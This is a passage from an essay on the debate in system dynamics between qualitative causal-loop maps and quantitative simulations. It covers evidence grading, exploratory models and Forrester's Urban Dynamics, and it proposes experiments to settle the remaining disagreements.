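| Detail | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.231 | 0.692 |
| Predicting behaviour | 0.305 | 0.066 | 0.615 | 0.319 |
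| Overall score | | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The map and the small simulation score about the same. The small simulation scores higher than the large one on predicting behaviour because Coyle assumes that a large model is harder to rid of errors. For a second client, who cares most about detail, the large simulation scores 0.42 and the map 0.22. That client's first answers contradicted one another so much that they might as well have been random. Coyle thinks that finding such confusion before a project starts is useful in itself.

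Coyle says repeatedly that all of these figures are invented to demonstrate the method. They measure what a client wants, not whether the advice turns out to be right, so a misleading map would score as well on cost and clarity as a sound one. The example does show how small the disagreement had become. Coyle gave the map the lowest rating for predicting behaviour, and he accepted Richardson's view that maps offer insight into structure and simulations into dynamics.

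### Grading the evidence

Homer later suggested that the two camps could coexist if everyone labelled their work honestly. In his article for the System Dynamics Society, he borrows the idea of levels of evidence from medicine. Work gets an "A" if it can be tested reliably and has strong evidence for both its structure, such as expert interviews and studies of cause and effect, and its behaviour, meaning that its output matches historical records. Work with strong evidence of only one kind gets at most a "B", and work with neither gets a "C". A map can get at most a "B" because it can't be run to produce output for comparison with historical records.

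Homer expects people who draw maps to admit that their work is never decisive, and people who simulate to admit that a poorly supported model may be no more reliable than a good map. By his standard, the Maya simulation would probably get a C, because its structure came from a conjecture and its output contradicted the record. Coyle's hospital map, drawn from talks with one consultant, might not do any better. The best-documented parts of the Foresight obesity map could perhaps earn a B.

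The grades would help a minister weigh a well-sourced map against a simulation full of guesses. They wouldn't help much with a decision that depended on a quantity, such as how many nurses to train, because the better-graded map wouldn't contain the number. The grades also reflect the priorities of Homer, who accepts in *Best practices in system dynamics, revisited* (2019) that engaging a group or building consensus can be important, but says he puts reliability first when he has to choose.

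### When the question is what people think

*Why we do not always simulate*, by de Gooyert, Bleijenbergh and six colleagues, argues that the right method depends on the question. Researchers who ask how long a shortage of nurses will last need data and probably a simulation. But constructivist researchers ask what a problem means to the people involved in it. They might ask how nurses, managers and patients each understand the shortage. The answer consists of those people's beliefs, including the mistaken ones, so a simulation that corrected the beliefs would lead the researchers further from it.

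De Gooyert and colleagues consider a map valid if the participants recognise their own views in it. Researchers can check this by giving participants plenty of opportunity to change the map and regularly asking them whether it represents what they think. De Gooyert and colleagues add that powerful people tend to decide how everyone else sees a problem, and that a well-run workshop can give other views a hearing. At the Los Angeles workshop on substance use, for example, the organisers learned that the families were worried about other things, so a simulation of substance use would have been irrelevant.

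This defence is convincing for the questions it covers, but many groups then use their maps for something else. A council that spends money because of an arrow on a map is relying on the arrow being true, regardless of how many participants believed in it. A report makes the same shift when it moves from what residents think to what the council should do. Homer complains about workshops where people stop at a map and then claim to have found out how the system behaves, and De Gooyert and colleagues don't defend that practice.

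### Recent attempts at peace

In *Building Confidence in Exploratory Models*, a paper for the field's 2023 conference, Richardson defends something between a map and a fully calibrated simulation. An exploratory model has equations and runs on a computer, but its numbers come mainly from memory, judgement and plausibility. He points out that the same conference asked in 2017 for work "rigorously grounded in data", a standard that would have excluded Forrester's most famous models. Forrester thought an exact statement was useful even when it was inaccurate, because a modeller who assumes some numbers and works out the consequences can learn what kinds of things might happen.

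*Urban Dynamics* is Richardson's best example. Forrester wanted to know why old cities decline, and he deliberately left the suburbs out of his model. If the simulated city had not decayed, he would have had to conclude that suburbs were crucial. It did decay, so they weren't necessary for the pattern. Nobody could have run this test on a map, though it doesn't prove that suburbs played no part in the decline of any real city. The model's results also surprised Forrester. He told Richardson that he spent two weeks testing the favourite policy of the time, building cheap housing, and found that it helped at first but later did nothing or made matters worse. He tried demolishing some of the worst housing only after that.

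Richardson suggests several ways to make guessed numbers more trustworthy. He says individual values matter less than whether they fit together. In a model of a city, the number of workers should stay close to the number of jobs, and buildings cannot cover more land than the city has. He also recommends showing many runs, describing each in real-world terms, and considering more than one explanation for the problem. The Maya model would have failed such a check because its population had an average age of eight months.

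In *Bridging the Divide*, Clancy and Zaini take a recent list of five defining features of system dynamics models and find that causal-loop diagrams share four: causal feedback, a central place for accumulations and delays, continuous time, and analysis that focuses on feedback. The remaining feature is equations, and they argue that maps have "mental equations", such as the belief that one variable rises when another does.

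This may help a society decide whose papers belong at its conference, but it helps a policy maker less, because the one feature that differs is the one in dispute. Clancy and Zaini themselves say that people who use mental equations aren't performing calculations. Calling accumulation central to causal-loop diagrams also overstates its role, since most of them draw stocks and flows the same way.

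### How to settle what remains

*System Dynamics and Systems Thinking* observes that these debates are seldom systematic. Each side criticises the other's weakest work, and a client who receives a map never learns what a simulation would have added. The German classroom trial compared arrow diagrams with a simulation app, but it tested children's understanding of climate change. Researchers could test the four remaining disagreements more directly.

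Richardson thinks people can predict a system's behaviour from a map only if the map is simple or familiar, whereas Wolstenholme hoped that a careful analyst could simulate each loop by hand. Researchers could test this by taking simulation models that have already passed demanding tests, removing the equations, and asking experienced modellers and officials to predict from the maps what a policy would do. They would then compare the predictions with the original simulations. Half of the maps should be familiar archetypes. If the experienced modellers did well on the unfamiliar maps too, Sterman would be right that simulating trains people's intuition, and a ministry could rely more on a map if it hired an experienced modeller to read it.

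To find out whether guessed numbers help, researchers would need a system with good records, such as a hospital that has measured staff morale for years. They would hide those measurements from two sets of teams. One set would recommend a policy from a map, and the other would guess the missing values, run a simulation, and test how much the results depended on the guesses. The researchers would then compare the recommended policies using a model fitted to the full records. They could repeat the test with more variables hidden each time and look for the point at which guessing starts to do harm. Coyle believed such a point exists, and Homer and Oliva would expect modelers to reach it rarely.

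A fair test of whether simulation is worth its cost would give both teams equal budgets. The mapping team could use the month that the simulation team spends writing equations to interview more people or count the patients on the GPs' informal lists. If the simulation still led to better decisions, Coyle's objection about cost would be much weaker.

The last disagreement is about whether a map or a simulation makes an error more convincing. Coyle feared that clients would take rough simulations for precise answers, while Sterman warned that diagrams can give false confidence. Researchers could test this by putting the same mistake into a map and a simulation, showing each to a different group of officials, and recording how many notice it and how confident the others are. The result might matter more than the other three to a minister who will never check the equations or the arrows.
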